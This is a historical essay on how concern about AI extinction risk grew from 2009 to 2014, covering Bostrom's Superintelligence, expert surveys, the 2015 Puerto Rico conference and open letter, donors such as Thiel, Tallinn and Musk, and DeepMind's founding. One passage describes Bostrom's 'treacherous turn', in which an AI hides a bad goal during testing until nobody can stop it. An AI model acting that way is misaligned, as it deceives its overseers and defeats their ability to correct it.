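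But the panel's message was reassuring. Nothing suggests that Microsoft influenced the findings, and most of the speakers at the briefing came from universities, although a software company could benefit when experts tell the public not to worry. Horvitz also kept pursuing the subject, and *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traced a much longer study of AI's effects back to the panel. If industry had a position on AI extinction in 2009, it was that the public should not expect it, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI companies invented the story.

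Concern about AI existential risk is older than the frontier labs. The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate and the AAAI panel took place before 2010, the year DeepMind began. Chalmers published that same year, and Karnofsky's criticism and the Cambridge centre came in 2012. But neither Chalmers, a university philosopher, nor Karnofsky, who was advising donors not to give, had an AI product to sell.

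## The concern reaches mainstream AI research, 2014 and 2015

Until 2013, AI professors could easily ignore the argument that AI might cause human extinction, because few of the people making it were prominent in AI research. That became harder when Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, raised the danger on a panel at the 2013 International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence, a year before Bostrom's book appeared. Russell had written the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, with Peter Norvig, later a research director at Google.

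Russell revived Wiener's old problem. In 2016 he and the political scientist Allan Dafoe published *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, which traced the risk to "an optimization process more intelligent than the humans who specified its objectives". They credited Wiener with stating the problem in 1960 and wrote that nobody had solved it since. Some younger researchers still dismissed Russell as part of "good old-fashioned AI", the hand-written programs that machine learning was replacing, but Wiener's problem also arises when a machine learns how to reach its objective.

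On 1 May 2014 the Independent published an article by Russell and three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, tied to *Transcendence*, a new film about AI. Russell was the only one of the four who worked on AI. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) quotes the article's central warning that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, but might also be the last, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". Hawking gave the warning a worldwide audience.

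### What *Superintelligence* added

Oxford University Press published Bostrom's *Superintelligence* that summer. Much of its argument came from the papers of 2002 to 2008, but Bostrom put the pieces in one place and worked on their weak points. One of these was Good's unstated premise about how much each gain in intelligence helps to produce the next. Bostrom expressed the question as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

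Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that people and machines put into improving a system. Recalcitrance is the difficulty of improving it further. Once an AI does most of the work of improving itself, the effort grows with its intelligence. If the difficulty stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially. If the difficulty doubles whenever intelligence doubles, intelligence grows only linearly. The ratio of optimization power to recalcitrance identifies what Hanson and Yudkowsky had disagreed about, though it can't be used to determine which case is real.

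Bart Selman, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel, thought the difficulty would rise steeply. He told Popular Science, in *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), that newcomers underestimate how badly many problems scale. If a program must try every combination of a set of yes-or-no choices, each extra choice doubles the work, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more choices. This is a serious objection to the idea that more computing power guarantees an intelligence explosion, but it is weaker against a machine that finds shortcuts, as AI programs usually do with such problems.

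Bostrom also described a danger he called the *treacherous turn*, in which an AI with a bad goal cooperates while it is weak and reveals that goal only once nobody can stop it. Good behaviour during testing would then be poor evidence of good goals. The argument depends on the AI becoming a competent deceiver before it makes any clumsy attempts that people would notice.

Dafoe and Russell quote Bostrom as saying that an imminent big breakthrough was "no part of the argument."

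The book did well outside the field, and Bill Gates supplied a quotation for the cover. Many AI researchers dismissed it as philosophy, and the leaders of deep learning, the neural network method that had begun to transform the field in 2012, played down the danger. In May 2015, Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* pointed out that Gates, Hawking and Elon Musk, the best-known people warning about AI, were not AI researchers. The post instead highlighted Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle. Etzioni objected that the dystopian view "equates intelligence with autonomy". Karnofsky had made a similar point, that a clever machine need not be an agent.

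### The Müller–Bostrom survey

In 2012 and 2013, while Bostrom was writing the book, he and the philosopher Vincent Müller sent a short questionnaire to four groups to find out what experts believed. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents gave the year by which they thought such a machine had a 50 per cent chance of existing. Then, assuming that it would exist at some point, they assigned probabilities totalling 100 per cent to five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

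| Group | Answers / invitations | Median year for a 50% chance | Average chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome | Extremely bad only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 / 88 | 2048 | 35% | 18% |
| Conferences on AGI and its impacts | 72 / 111 | 2040 | 36% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 / 250 | 2050 | 19% | 6% |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 / 100 | 2050 | 21% | 8% |
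| All | 170 / 549 | 2040 | 31% | 18% |

The typical respondent also saw a 75 per cent chance that machines would greatly surpass people within 30 years of reaching the human level, but only a 10 per cent chance of this happening within two years. The experts therefore took superintelligence seriously, but they did not expect it to follow within days, which Bostrom had considered possible in 2003.

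The 31 per cent chance of a bad outcome, the figure that attracts attention, depends heavily on who was in the sample. Of the 170 answers, 115 came from people at conferences that Müller or Bostrom had organised or hosted. These groups were much gloomier than the other two, whose members mostly did technical work and probably did not know the two philosophers. The technical groups put the chance of a bad outcome at about 20 per cent and of existential catastrophe at about 7 per cent. These are high figures for a field that supposedly regarded the subject as science fiction, but they are averages of only 55 answers, so a few very worried people could have pulled them up.

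People who thought the subject misguided also had less reason to reply. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. These answers did not suggest that non-respondents expected later dates, but three are too few to be sure, and the comparison did not cover views on how dangerous AI was.

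The same paper describes a 1972 poll in which the British AI researcher Donald Michie questioned 67 computer scientists working in or near the field. Of those who answered a question about the risk of machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called it "negligible" and most of the rest called it "substantial". Michie's poll was also small, but it suggests that researchers would admit to the worry on a questionnaire long before they would organise a conference about it.

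### Puerto Rico, January 2015

Tegmark, a professor at MIT, founded the Future of Life Institute in March 2014 with Jaan Tallinn, the cosmologist Anthony Aguirre and two younger researchers, Viktoriya Krakovna and Meia Chita-Tegmark. It was a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, especially advanced AI. Krakovna was a doctoral student in statistics at Harvard and later joined DeepMind.

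From 2 to 5 January 2015 the new institute brought about 70 people to a hotel in San Juan, Puerto Rico. Tallinn, the institute and the Cambridge centre he had co-founded paid for the meeting. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists eleven people on the scientific organising committee. Five of them worked for technology companies: Norvig of Google, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and DeepMind's three founders, Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Google had bought DeepMind a year earlier. The academics on the committee included Russell, Selman and Tegmark.

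Hassabis and Legg, whose company was trying to build AGI, both took part in sessions on the same day. In the morning, Hassabis spoke in a session on how and when someone would create human-level AI. In the afternoon, Legg joined a panel with Vernor Vinge and Yudkowsky, who had spent years warning about AGI. The panel was part of a session titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?", in which Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Musk gave talks.

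Horvitz's AAAI panel had no members from the Singularity Institute, but in San Juan nonprofit researchers and company staff planned the event and spoke at it together. Musk and Ilya Sutskever, a Google researcher, also attended, and both helped to found OpenAI that December. From this point on, a university post alone does not make a professor's warning independent of the industry. That also depends on who organised the event and who else contributed to the text.

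The biographies in the Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) show that Google sent not only scientists but also its general counsel, Kent Walker; a senior manager from its public policy team; and a member of staff who was helping to shape its "vision and strategy" for AI. Walker sat on a panel in the session on law, which began with the question of how legislation could "best protect the AI industry and consumers". The programme's example was self-driving cars, whose makers might face thousands of lawsuits even if the cars halved road deaths. That gives a company a motive to limit its liability, which it can pursue without raising fears of extinction, although the question's wording could suggest early regulatory capture. The organisers admitted no press and barred participants from sharing one another's remarks without permission, so outsiders cannot check how the discussion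 went.

### The open letter

The institute released an open letter on 11 January. The first wave had more than 70 signatories, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), an announcement by CSER, the Cambridge centre. They included DeepMind's founders, about six other Google employees and both founders of Vicarious, an AI start-up. More than 8,000 people had signed by the time the institute compiled its list of prominent names, which also includes Jen-Hsun Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker NVIDIA. The journal *AI Magazine* printed the letter that December in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, where it was credited to Russell, Dietterich and colleagues (2015). Six of the ten people credited worked for companies.

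The letter is four paragraphs long. Its signatories wrote that AI was progressing steadily, that it might help to eradicate disease and poverty, and that researchers should study how to make it "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable. Their strongest warnings were a reference to "potential pitfalls" and the sentence "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter does not mention extinction, superintelligence or loss of control, but a longer list of research priorities published with it has a section on superintelligence.

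News outlets reported the letter as a warning of doom anyway. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University who thought a machine takeover would probably never happen, collected some of the headlines, including "Top Scientists Have an Ominous Warning About Artificial Intelligence" (Littman 2015). Selman told Popular Science that the letter was partly meant to calm such fears, and that AI taking over was "not that big of a worry for us". Krakovna was alarmed that reporters had concentrated on superintelligence. A few days later Musk promised the institute $10 million for research and talked about outcomes from which civilisation might not recover, so the public heard the reassurance and the warning almost together.

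A signature is therefore weak evidence that the signer feared extinction. Etzioni signed, and so did another sceptic, Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory. Both could agree that AI systems should do what people want. Moderate language won the support of mainstream researchers, but it meant leaving out the claim that had made the subject controversial.

The letter does not support the claim that AI companies invented the extinction story. Company scientists could have signed a dramatic warning alongside Hawking, but the document they signed was mild. It fits the selection claim better. The signers called for more research and did not propose limits on development, licences or a delay, so the letter placed no burden on the companies and might have brought their field more money. Joy's proposal in 2000 to give up whole lines of research had no comparable support from industry. A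 simpler explanation for the letter's wording may be that 70 people with different opinions will agree only on something bland.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, who had sat on the AAAI panel and was now chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the most famous dismissal of the concern. In an early 2015 interview, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. People may one day settle and overcrowd Mars, but nobody can do anything useful about that now. Ng, who was more worried about unemployment, repeated the comparison at a conference in March 2016, as Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*.

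Ng saw no path from existing software to machines with sentience or evil intentions. He also thought that human-level AI would need very different algorithms, since translation programs had already processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime and still translated worse than people. Programs trained on even more text now translate well, which weakens his evidence. But they use a design from 2017, so he was partly right that progress needed new ideas.

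Ng's point about evil intentions misses Bostrom's argument, in which the paperclip machine has none and may not be conscious. His point about distance is better. If human-level AI is 300 years away, research on controlling it today will probably be wasted. But if it is 40 years away and the research takes 40 years, the work has to begin at once. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) had made this case two months earlier. It predicted that human-level AI would arrive later than most AI scientists expected, but that making it safe would take several decades of research and coordination. The comparison with Mars works only if we are confident that human-level AI is very distant. Ng spoke of hundreds or thousands of years, while the highly cited researchers in the Müller–Bostrom survey gave a median of 2050.

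In 2015, AI companies had no common position on AI risk. Ng, speaking as one of "those of us shipping AI technology", told the public not to worry, as Samuel had done at IBM. Meanwhile, DeepMind's founders were helping to organise a conference on the danger.

### Etzioni's survey

Etzioni distrusted the Müller–Bostrom figures and ran a survey of his own. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, in March 2016 AAAI sent one anonymous question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, a title it gives to researchers with long records of achievement. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. Eighty fellows replied:

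- None chose the next 10 years.
- 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years.
- 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years.
- 25 per cent chose never.

In *MIT Technology Review* that September, Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

Dafoe and Russell replied that his survey had not asked about threats. Russell had answered "more than 25 years" and was astonished to be counted among the unworried. They added that the same data could have supported the headline that 75 per cent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. The results also agree with the earlier survey, in which the most cited authors gave even odds of human-level AI by 2050 and expected superintelligence later still. Russell and Dafoe also pointed out that dismissing a risk because it is more than 25 years away would excuse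 people from thinking about climate change.

Dafoe and Russell's criticism of Etzioni's inference is right, but his survey was still useful. Its response rate was 41 per cent, compared with the 29 per cent Müller and Bostrom got from the most cited authors, and it reached people with no link to Bostrom. It is good evidence that senior researchers in 2016 did not expect superintelligence soon. Dafoe and Russell also relied on a small sample when they wrote that more than half of the most cited authors who replied to Bostrom saw at least a 15 per cent chance of a bad outcome. Only 29 had replied, and a "bad" outcome could mean many things other than extinction.

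In a published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He wrote that the two sides still disagreed on many details, but he did not defend the inference from "not within 25 years" to "not a threat".

In a different survey of AI researchers in 2016, 49 per cent thought society should give AI safety research more priority than it was getting, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

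## Who paid for the early work

In January 2015, Elon Musk promised the Future of Life Institute $10 million, more than MIRI had received in the previous six years combined. Musk had also invested in DeepMind, as had Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn, two of MIRI's most important early donors. From about 2011, some of the people who paid for the early work therefore had a financial stake in AI. People who give the historical reply often add that the early warners had nothing to sell, which is broadly true of those who wrote the warnings but not of these funders.

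### Small budgets and a few large gifts

The yearly incomes below are in thousands of dollars. All but the 2009 figure come from American tax returns, as collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* and *Future Of Life Institute*. Amy Willey, the Singularity Institute's chief operating officer, gave the 2009 figure to GiveWell, whose notes Open Philanthropy hosts.

| Organisation | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | Main early donors |
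|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singularity Institute (MIRI from 2013) | 632 | 915 | 946 | 1,634 | 1,722 | 1,128 | 1,659 | Thiel, Tallinn |
| Future of Life Institute | – | – | – | – | – | 201 | 2,107 | Musk |
| Future of Humanity Institute, Oxford | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | James Martin, through his Oxford school |
| Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | Tallinn |

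The Oxford and Cambridge centres belonged to British universities and did not file American returns of their own.

Google reportedly paid at least $400 million for DeepMind in January 2014. That was about 300 times the combined income of MIRI and the Future of Life Institute that year, though a purchase price is not directly comparable to annual income.

The Future of Life Institute's income for 2015 was far below the $10 million that Musk had promised. He may have paid in instalments, since contributions from all donors came to $10.4 million from 2015 to 2018, but ProPublica's figures do not separate his money from other people's. They do show that the institute paid no salaries in 2014 or 2015, so its founders were not living on the donations.

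The Singularity Institute had one thing to sell, its annual conference, the Singularity Summit. According to Reinhart's *SIAI*, the institute began charging for admission and accepting sponsors in 2008. In 2011 it earned $282,134 from its programmes, which was 30 per cent of its income, and probably almost all of that money came from the conference. The institute therefore gained from public interest in superintelligence, whether people came out of fear or enthusiasm. It sold the conference to Singularity University in December 2012.

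Most of the remaining money came from donors. Reinhart found that Thiel and several others supplied most of the revenue, though he had expected many small gifts. In 2007, three people gave $323,000 between them. Staff told GiveWell in February 2011 that Thiel had provided $250,000 of the $500,000 to $700,000 they had raised over the past year, or 36 to 50 per cent.

The institute probably depended less on him after that. MIRI's *Top Contributors* lists the Thiel Foundation's lifetime giving as $1,627,000 and Tallinn's as $1,631,447, including matching funds that his gifts attracted. If those totals are complete, the two men supplied at most about two-fifths of the institute's income from 2010 to 2015. Their actual share was lower, because both totals include gifts from other years.

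### Thiel's gifts came before DeepMind

Thiel co-founded the payment company PayPal and was its chief executive until 2002. From 20 December 2005 to 19 February 2006 he matched donations to the Singularity Institute up to $100,000. According to Timelines Wiki, he joined its board of advisers six days before the matching period ended. He also helped to start the Singularity Summit that spring. DeepMind was founded in 2010, so he cannot have made these gifts to promote his stake in it.

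Thiel also supported efforts to develop AI safely, as well as warnings about its risks. In May 2007 he backed a second matching challenge, this time for $400,000. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) described its purpose as long-term research to develop such systems and make them safe. Fight Aging!'s *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition* (2007) reprints part of the appeal, which presented powerful AI as both an opportunity and a risk. The reprint includes a statement from a donor, apparently Thiel, who pledged $200,000 and offered another $50,000 if others met half the challenge within 45 days. The donor called the ideas of a singularity and Friendly AI "powerful, but more importantly, relevant now".

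The institute still intended to build AGI, so Thiel was supporting an AI project as well as a group that worried about AI. But the institute was a charity and could not pay him a return.

AI was also a fairly small part of his giving. In September 2006 he pledged $3.5 million to the Methuselah Foundation for research on ageing, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Entrepreneur Gives $3.5-Million for Anti-Aging Research* (2006) reported. The pledge was 35 times the limit of his first challenge for the Singularity Institute.

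In December 2010 Thiel held an event for eight unusual nonprofits and offered to match up to $1,000 per guest for each of them. A reporter quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Foresight presents in Thiel Foundation fundraiser* guessed that 200 people came, which would have limited Thiel's contribution to $200,000 per group. The eight included the Singularity Institute and the Seasteading Institute, which promotes settlements at sea. A taste for neglected futurist projects explains the list better than a plan to advertise AI, which would account for only a small part of it.

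Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, became one of DeepMind's first investors soon after the company began, through a connection he made at the Singularity Institute's conference. From then on, Thiel was funding both DeepMind and warnings about AI risk. Hagey, in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, credits Yudkowsky with strongly influencing Thiel's early AI investments.

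Peter Thiel has stopped supporting MIRI. MIRI lists the Thiel Foundation as a past contributor, a category for donors who gave less than $500 in the five years before April 2026. MIRI began calling for a halt to AI development during those years.

### Tallinn and Musk

Tallinn gave his first large gift and invested in DeepMind at around the same time. According to the institute's staff, he first spent several days in the San Francisco Bay Area looking for someone with a good rebuttal to its ideas, and found nobody. The staff were describing a new donor, so their account may be a little flattering. From 21 December 2010, he and another donor, Edwin Evans, matched gifts to the institute up to $125,000.

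Tallinn became an early investor in DeepMind soon afterwards. He also helped start the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute, where he was an unpaid director. In 2021 he led Anthropic's first major funding round. He has said he invests in AI companies to stay close to the people building the technology and press them on safety.

Musk had invested in AI companies before he made his promise to the Future of Life Institute in January 2015. He bought a stake in DeepMind before Google acquired it in January 2014, and that March he joined a group of investors in Vicarious. In a television interview in June, he said he had invested to keep an eye on AI, which might turn out to be dangerous, rather than to make a return. He and Thiel were also among the donors who together pledged $1 billion to OpenAI in December 2015, but OpenAI was a nonprofit, so they received no shares.

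### What the donors could gain

A cynic could argue that the donors paid for warnings because the warnings helped their companies. The small size of the gifts does not refute this, because an investor whose stake might be worth millions could easily spend a few hundred thousand dollars on publicity.

The dates are a bigger problem. Google bought out DeepMind's shareholders in January 2014, several months before Hawking's article and Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and a year before the Puerto Rico conference. By the time the warnings had a large audience, Thiel, Tallinn and Musk no longer owned any of DeepMind. While they did, few people outside a small circle listened to the Singularity Institute, and the AAAI panel had recently judged such fears alarmist, so a link with the institute might have put some investors off.

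Tallinn also kept giving to MIRI after the sale, and Musk promised his gift to the Future of Life Institute a year after it. The cynical explanation is still possible for Musk, who still had a stake in Vicarious, but there is no evidence that the gift helped that company.

Another explanation is that the donors feared AI and invested to gain influence over it. Tallinn and Musk have described their motives this way. The explanation fits Tallinn best, because he looked for objections before he gave money and has supported groups concerned with the danger ever since. But investors have an obvious reason to prefer this account to one in which they wanted to get rich, and a minority stake doesn't give its owner much control. Whatever investors intended, their money also helps a company build the technology they say they fear, and the race counter-charge depends on this.

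Neither explanation fits Thiel very well. Hagey presents him as a critic of technological stagnation. He probably gave to the institute because he liked ambitious ideas about the future, and the gifts brought him into contact with people who were starting AI companies. Those contacts led to a good investment, which didn't depend on anyone being frightened of AI. This gives the selection claim some support, since the institute grew with help from a donor at least as interested in building AI as in warning about it.

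### The authors and their donors

Taking a donor's money did not give an author a stake in the donor's investments. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000 in 2011, and his salary did not depend on DeepMind's success. Reinhart thought he could have earned a fair amount more as a programmer in industry. Bostrom had a university post. But an employee has a reason to please the people who fund his salary, so it matters whether Thiel or Tallinn changed what the authors wrote.

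Thiel's first matching challenge began in the last days of 2005, too late to fund most of the central texts. *Creating Friendly AI* and Bostrom's papers on existential risk and the paperclip machine had already appeared, and Yudkowsky's chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* dates from 2005.

The institute's statements of purpose changed while Thiel was a donor. The 2007 version is worded much like the fundraising challenge he backed that May. The institute may have chosen the words with donors in mind, but its aim stayed the same.

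The 2010 version is more awkward because it put theory ahead of building at about the time that Thiel and Tallinn were becoming investors in DeepMind, which wanted to build AGI. A suspicious reader might wonder whether the two men preferred a charity that would not compete with the company.

This is unlikely, because the staff told GiveWell in February 2011 that they still planned to build a Friendly AI and thought the project could eventually cost several million dollars a year. The institute had also been moving toward theory since about 2003, well before either man invested in DeepMind. Nothing in its published records or tax filings suggests that a donor asked for a change to the argument, although a private request would not appear there.

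In the same conversation, Karnofsky of GiveWell suggested that if the institute's staff had unusual insight into AI, they should be able to develop and market harmless products, such as programs for speech recognition or translation. This would have brought in money and shown sceptics that they were competent. The staff replied that publishing knowledge useful for building AGI could be dangerous and work against their mission. This reply also let them avoid a test they might have failed, but people who were using the danger to sell AI would be unlikely to give it.

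Yet they did not avoid the industry. When Karnofsky asked for signs that outsiders took them seriously, they mentioned Thiel and Tallinn, then added that Google had hired a friend of their community for its AGI team.

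## DeepMind's founders and AI risk, 2009 to 2014

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and a video game designer, and Legg was an AI theorist. Before he helped start the company, Legg had written that he feared AI, which is the clearest evidence of early concern from any of the three founders.

### Legg before DeepMind

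Legg's doctoral thesis was about AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by his supervisor, Marcus Hutter. Hutter combined an optimal method for predicting sequences with decision theory, according to *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), a notice of Legg's thesis defence from the Swiss university USI. AIXI considers every pattern that a computer program could produce, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the actions it expects to earn the most reward. No real computer could carry out this calculation. The thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (Legg, 2008), examines the limits real machines face in approximating such an agent and ends with the wider implications of superintelligence. Because AIXI pursues whatever reward it receives, it is a mathematical example of great capability without any human values.

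Legg also had a connection with the people warning about AI, having won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. When Despres asked about his work in *Interview with Shane Legg*, an undated early interview, Legg listed his current interests, starting with bias in financial markets and ending with the safety of advanced AI.

Legg set out his disagreement with Yudkowsky in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, a 2008 essay in which Yudkowsky argued that nobody should build AGI without knowing it was safe. As Legg understood the plan, Yudkowsky wanted to solve Friendly AI first and build a powerful AGI afterwards. Legg thought this was risky because people working on Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss something important. He also expected Friendliness to take longer to solve than the first powerful AGI would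 take to build, so anyone who started with Friendliness was unlikely to be the first to build one.

Yudkowsky answered that nobody could add safety to a finished design as a separate part. He also told Legg to ignore his rivals and the time remaining, because the problem would be just as hard however little time people had. Legg was not persuaded. He wrote that Yudkowsky's group was one of many and was attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. Most AI researchers he talked to thought the idea of AGI safety was "nuts", even those who expected superintelligent machines within a few decades. Legg summed up his position as "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI". If somebody was going to switch on such a machine, he preferred one that would "only probably kill us" to one whose builders had never considered safety.

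### From worrying to building

Legg did not say in these comments that he planned to start a company, but his reasoning points that way:

1. Someone will build a powerful AGI whether or not the people who fear it take part.
2. The first one will probably decide what happens to humanity.
3. A group that waits for a complete solution to safety will not build the first one.
4. Most of the people who might build it do not take the danger seriously.
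5. People who do take it seriously should therefore try to build it first, and make it as safe as they can in the time available.

The first four steps are more or less Legg's, and the fifth is a natural next move for someone with his skills. In the same comments, Ben Goertzel of the Singularity Institute suggested an alternative, a division of labour in which theorists like Yudkowsky would be well placed to guide what came next if a practical project made a breakthrough. But this would work only if the builders listened, and Legg's conversations with other researchers gave him little reason to expect that.

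A commenter called Vladimir objected that there is no point in reaching AGI sooner unless you know your plan leads to a better outcome. Legg replied that a better outcome might not be hard to provide, since the alternative was a machine built with no thought for safety. His reply is reasonable if the careful team's precautions make a real difference, but otherwise the team has only added another dangerous project.

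The fifth step also assumes that a new competitor doesn't change how the others behave. Suppose, for illustration, that a careless project has a 20 per cent chance of producing a safe AGI and a careful one has a 50 per cent chance. If a careful team enters the field and has a one in three chance of finishing first, the overall chance of a safe result rises from 20 to 30 per cent. But if its entry makes the others hurry, and their chance of a safe result falls to 5 per cent, the overall chance drops back to 20 per cent. If their chance falls any further, a safe result becomes less likely than if the careful team had stayed out.

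Another commenter thought that reasoning from a rival's recklessness was acceptable in itself, but went wrong when people did it in a biased way. For example, someone who would enjoy building AGI, and might become rich and famous by doing it, has a strong motive to think his own team is unusually careful.

In 2009 Legg gave a talk on superintelligence, which survives on video. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, who published *The Infinity Machine*, a biography of Hassabis, in 2026, credits the talk with leading to the founding of DeepMind. He described it in an interview with the podcaster Tim Ferriss, *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis*. Legg predicted superintelligence in 2030 and warned that it might do things people could not control. When someone in the audience pointed out that he had offered no remedy, Legg repeated the question, "How do we stop it?", and laughed.

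Mallaby thinks Legg laughed because annihilation is too absurd to contemplate with a straight face. A less charitable viewer might conclude that Legg wasn't very frightened. But describing the danger would have been an odd way to prepare the market for a company, since he had nothing to offer against it. Mallaby also calls the forecast "spot on", which is premature because 2030 has not arrived.

### The first investor

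An AGI company was very hard to fund in 2010. Mallaby told Ferriss that AI programs could not yet recognise a cat in a photograph, and that most people thought Hassabis's idea was nuts. The Singularity Summit was one of the few places where a founder could meet rich people who already believed AGI was possible, including Peter Thiel.

According to the Substack Millicosm's review of Mallaby's biography, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the summit, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to Thiel. Hagey also credits Yudkowsky with connecting DeepMind to Thiel and with inspiring one of its founders. Alton's *The end is nigh*, in the *Spectator*, says only that Yudkowsky "played a role" in introducing the founders to their first funder.

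In the version Mallaby gave Ferriss, the introduction was not enough, and the investment depended on Luke Nosek, a partner at Thiel's firm, Founders Fund. Nosek had backed Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX early and was looking for another founder like Musk. Thiel was interested but kept his distance, and the partners disliked the idea of a company in London. Nosek promised to fly there for board meetings. Founders Fund invested $2 million at a valuation of $4 million, which Mallaby says bought half the company. Jaan Tallinn's fund did not invest in that first round, but it joined the next two and ended up with about 1 per cent.

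These accounts are consistent, but they are recollections that appeared about fifteen years later, when DeepMind was famous and people had reason to claim a part in its origin. Mallaby also relied heavily on Hassabis, whom he talked with for more than thirty hours, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. Legg's comments from 2008 are better evidence of what a founder believed, because he wrote them before anyone knew the company would exist.

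The recollections suggest that the founders pitched investors on the power of AI. Hassabis told Mallaby that when some of the Founders Fund partners asked whether there would be a product, he felt they did not understand what AGI meant, because it would transform every product or make it obsolete. That argument did not depend on the risk of extinction. The founders' concern about that risk may still have helped with Tallinn, who would have found it easier to back a founder who already shared his fears.

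### Legg's forecasts in 2011

Legg kept discussing extinction after DeepMind had investors. LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI* records that in 2011 Alexander Kruel began asking researchers for their opinions on the dangers of AI. He introduced Legg, without mentioning DeepMind, as a computer scientist who worked on theoretical models of superintelligent machines.

| Kruel's question | Legg's answer |
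|---|---|
| Years by which human-level AI has a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of existing, if no war or disaster intervenes | 2018, 2028 and 2050 |
| Chance of human extinction if AI is badly done | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" within about a year of human-level AI |
| Chance that people suffer instead | Quite unlikely if this means prolonged suffering, since a machine that wanted to get rid of people would do so efficiently |
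| How AI compares with other existential risks | The greatest risk of the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second |
| Money needed to reduce the risk | Much more, although culture was a bigger problem than money |
| Awareness of the risk | Too low |

Legg's range of 5 to 50 per cent assumed, as Kruel had asked, that the AI was badly done, so it is not his estimate of the overall chance of extinction. He added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He was more definite about dates, giving human-level AI an even chance by 2028, twelve years before the median in the survey that Müller and Bostrom conducted soon afterwards. On 31 December 2011 he wrote on his blog that he was once again leaving his forecast unchanged, with 2025 as the most likely year.

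Legg was less sure than Yudkowsky about an intelligence explosion. He expected the human team that understood the first human-level AI to scale it up, and thought the machine would start improving itself only after that. He wrote that "we just don't know" whether its progress would then be very fast, or impossible because each gain in computing power would bring a smaller gain in intelligence.

Kruel also asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably safe before trying to build AGI. Legg called this a chicken and egg problem. Researchers did not agree on what intelligence was, or on how a human-level AI would work, so he expected abstract work on its safety to be "very shaky". This was the first of his 2008 objections to Yudkowsky, and it gives someone worried about AI another reason to build it. One reader replied that understanding AGI is not the same as trying to make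 one, since researchers could study a range of possible designs and check their safety before going further. The reader is right about the distinction, but theorists can't easily check the safety of designs that nobody knows how to specify. Legg's argument supports experiments with weak systems much more than it supports building a system strong enough to be dangerous.

Two of Legg's other answers are uncomfortable for a founder of DeepMind. He feared that greater awareness could be "a double edged sword", because large companies or governments might secretly panic and start an arms race. He was already working at DeepMind, which aimed to build AGI and could cause that panic if it succeeded. When Kruel asked for a milestone that would mean human-level AI was less than five years away, Legg suggested a machine that could learn a very wide range of games from raw sensory input and transfer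 what it learned from one game to another. This was close to DeepMind's own research programme. In an interview published by the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Hassabis recalled that the company had used games in its early days as "the perfect proving ground" for its algorithms.

The interview came too late to count as a warning from before the labs if the cut-off is strictly 2010. But it would have been a poor advertisement for DeepMind, because it did not reveal that the company existed.

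### What Hassabis and Suleyman wanted

Hassabis seems to have come to AGI mainly through science. Thiel told Mallaby that the one thing Hassabis needed to do was build AGI, and that he would happily have done it at a university if that had been possible. Hassabis said in a conversation with a Google colleague, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), that he had always been fascinated by what a computer can and cannot model, and by what the answer would reveal about the nature of reality. He told Mallaby that understanding nature would bring him closer to what he would call God.

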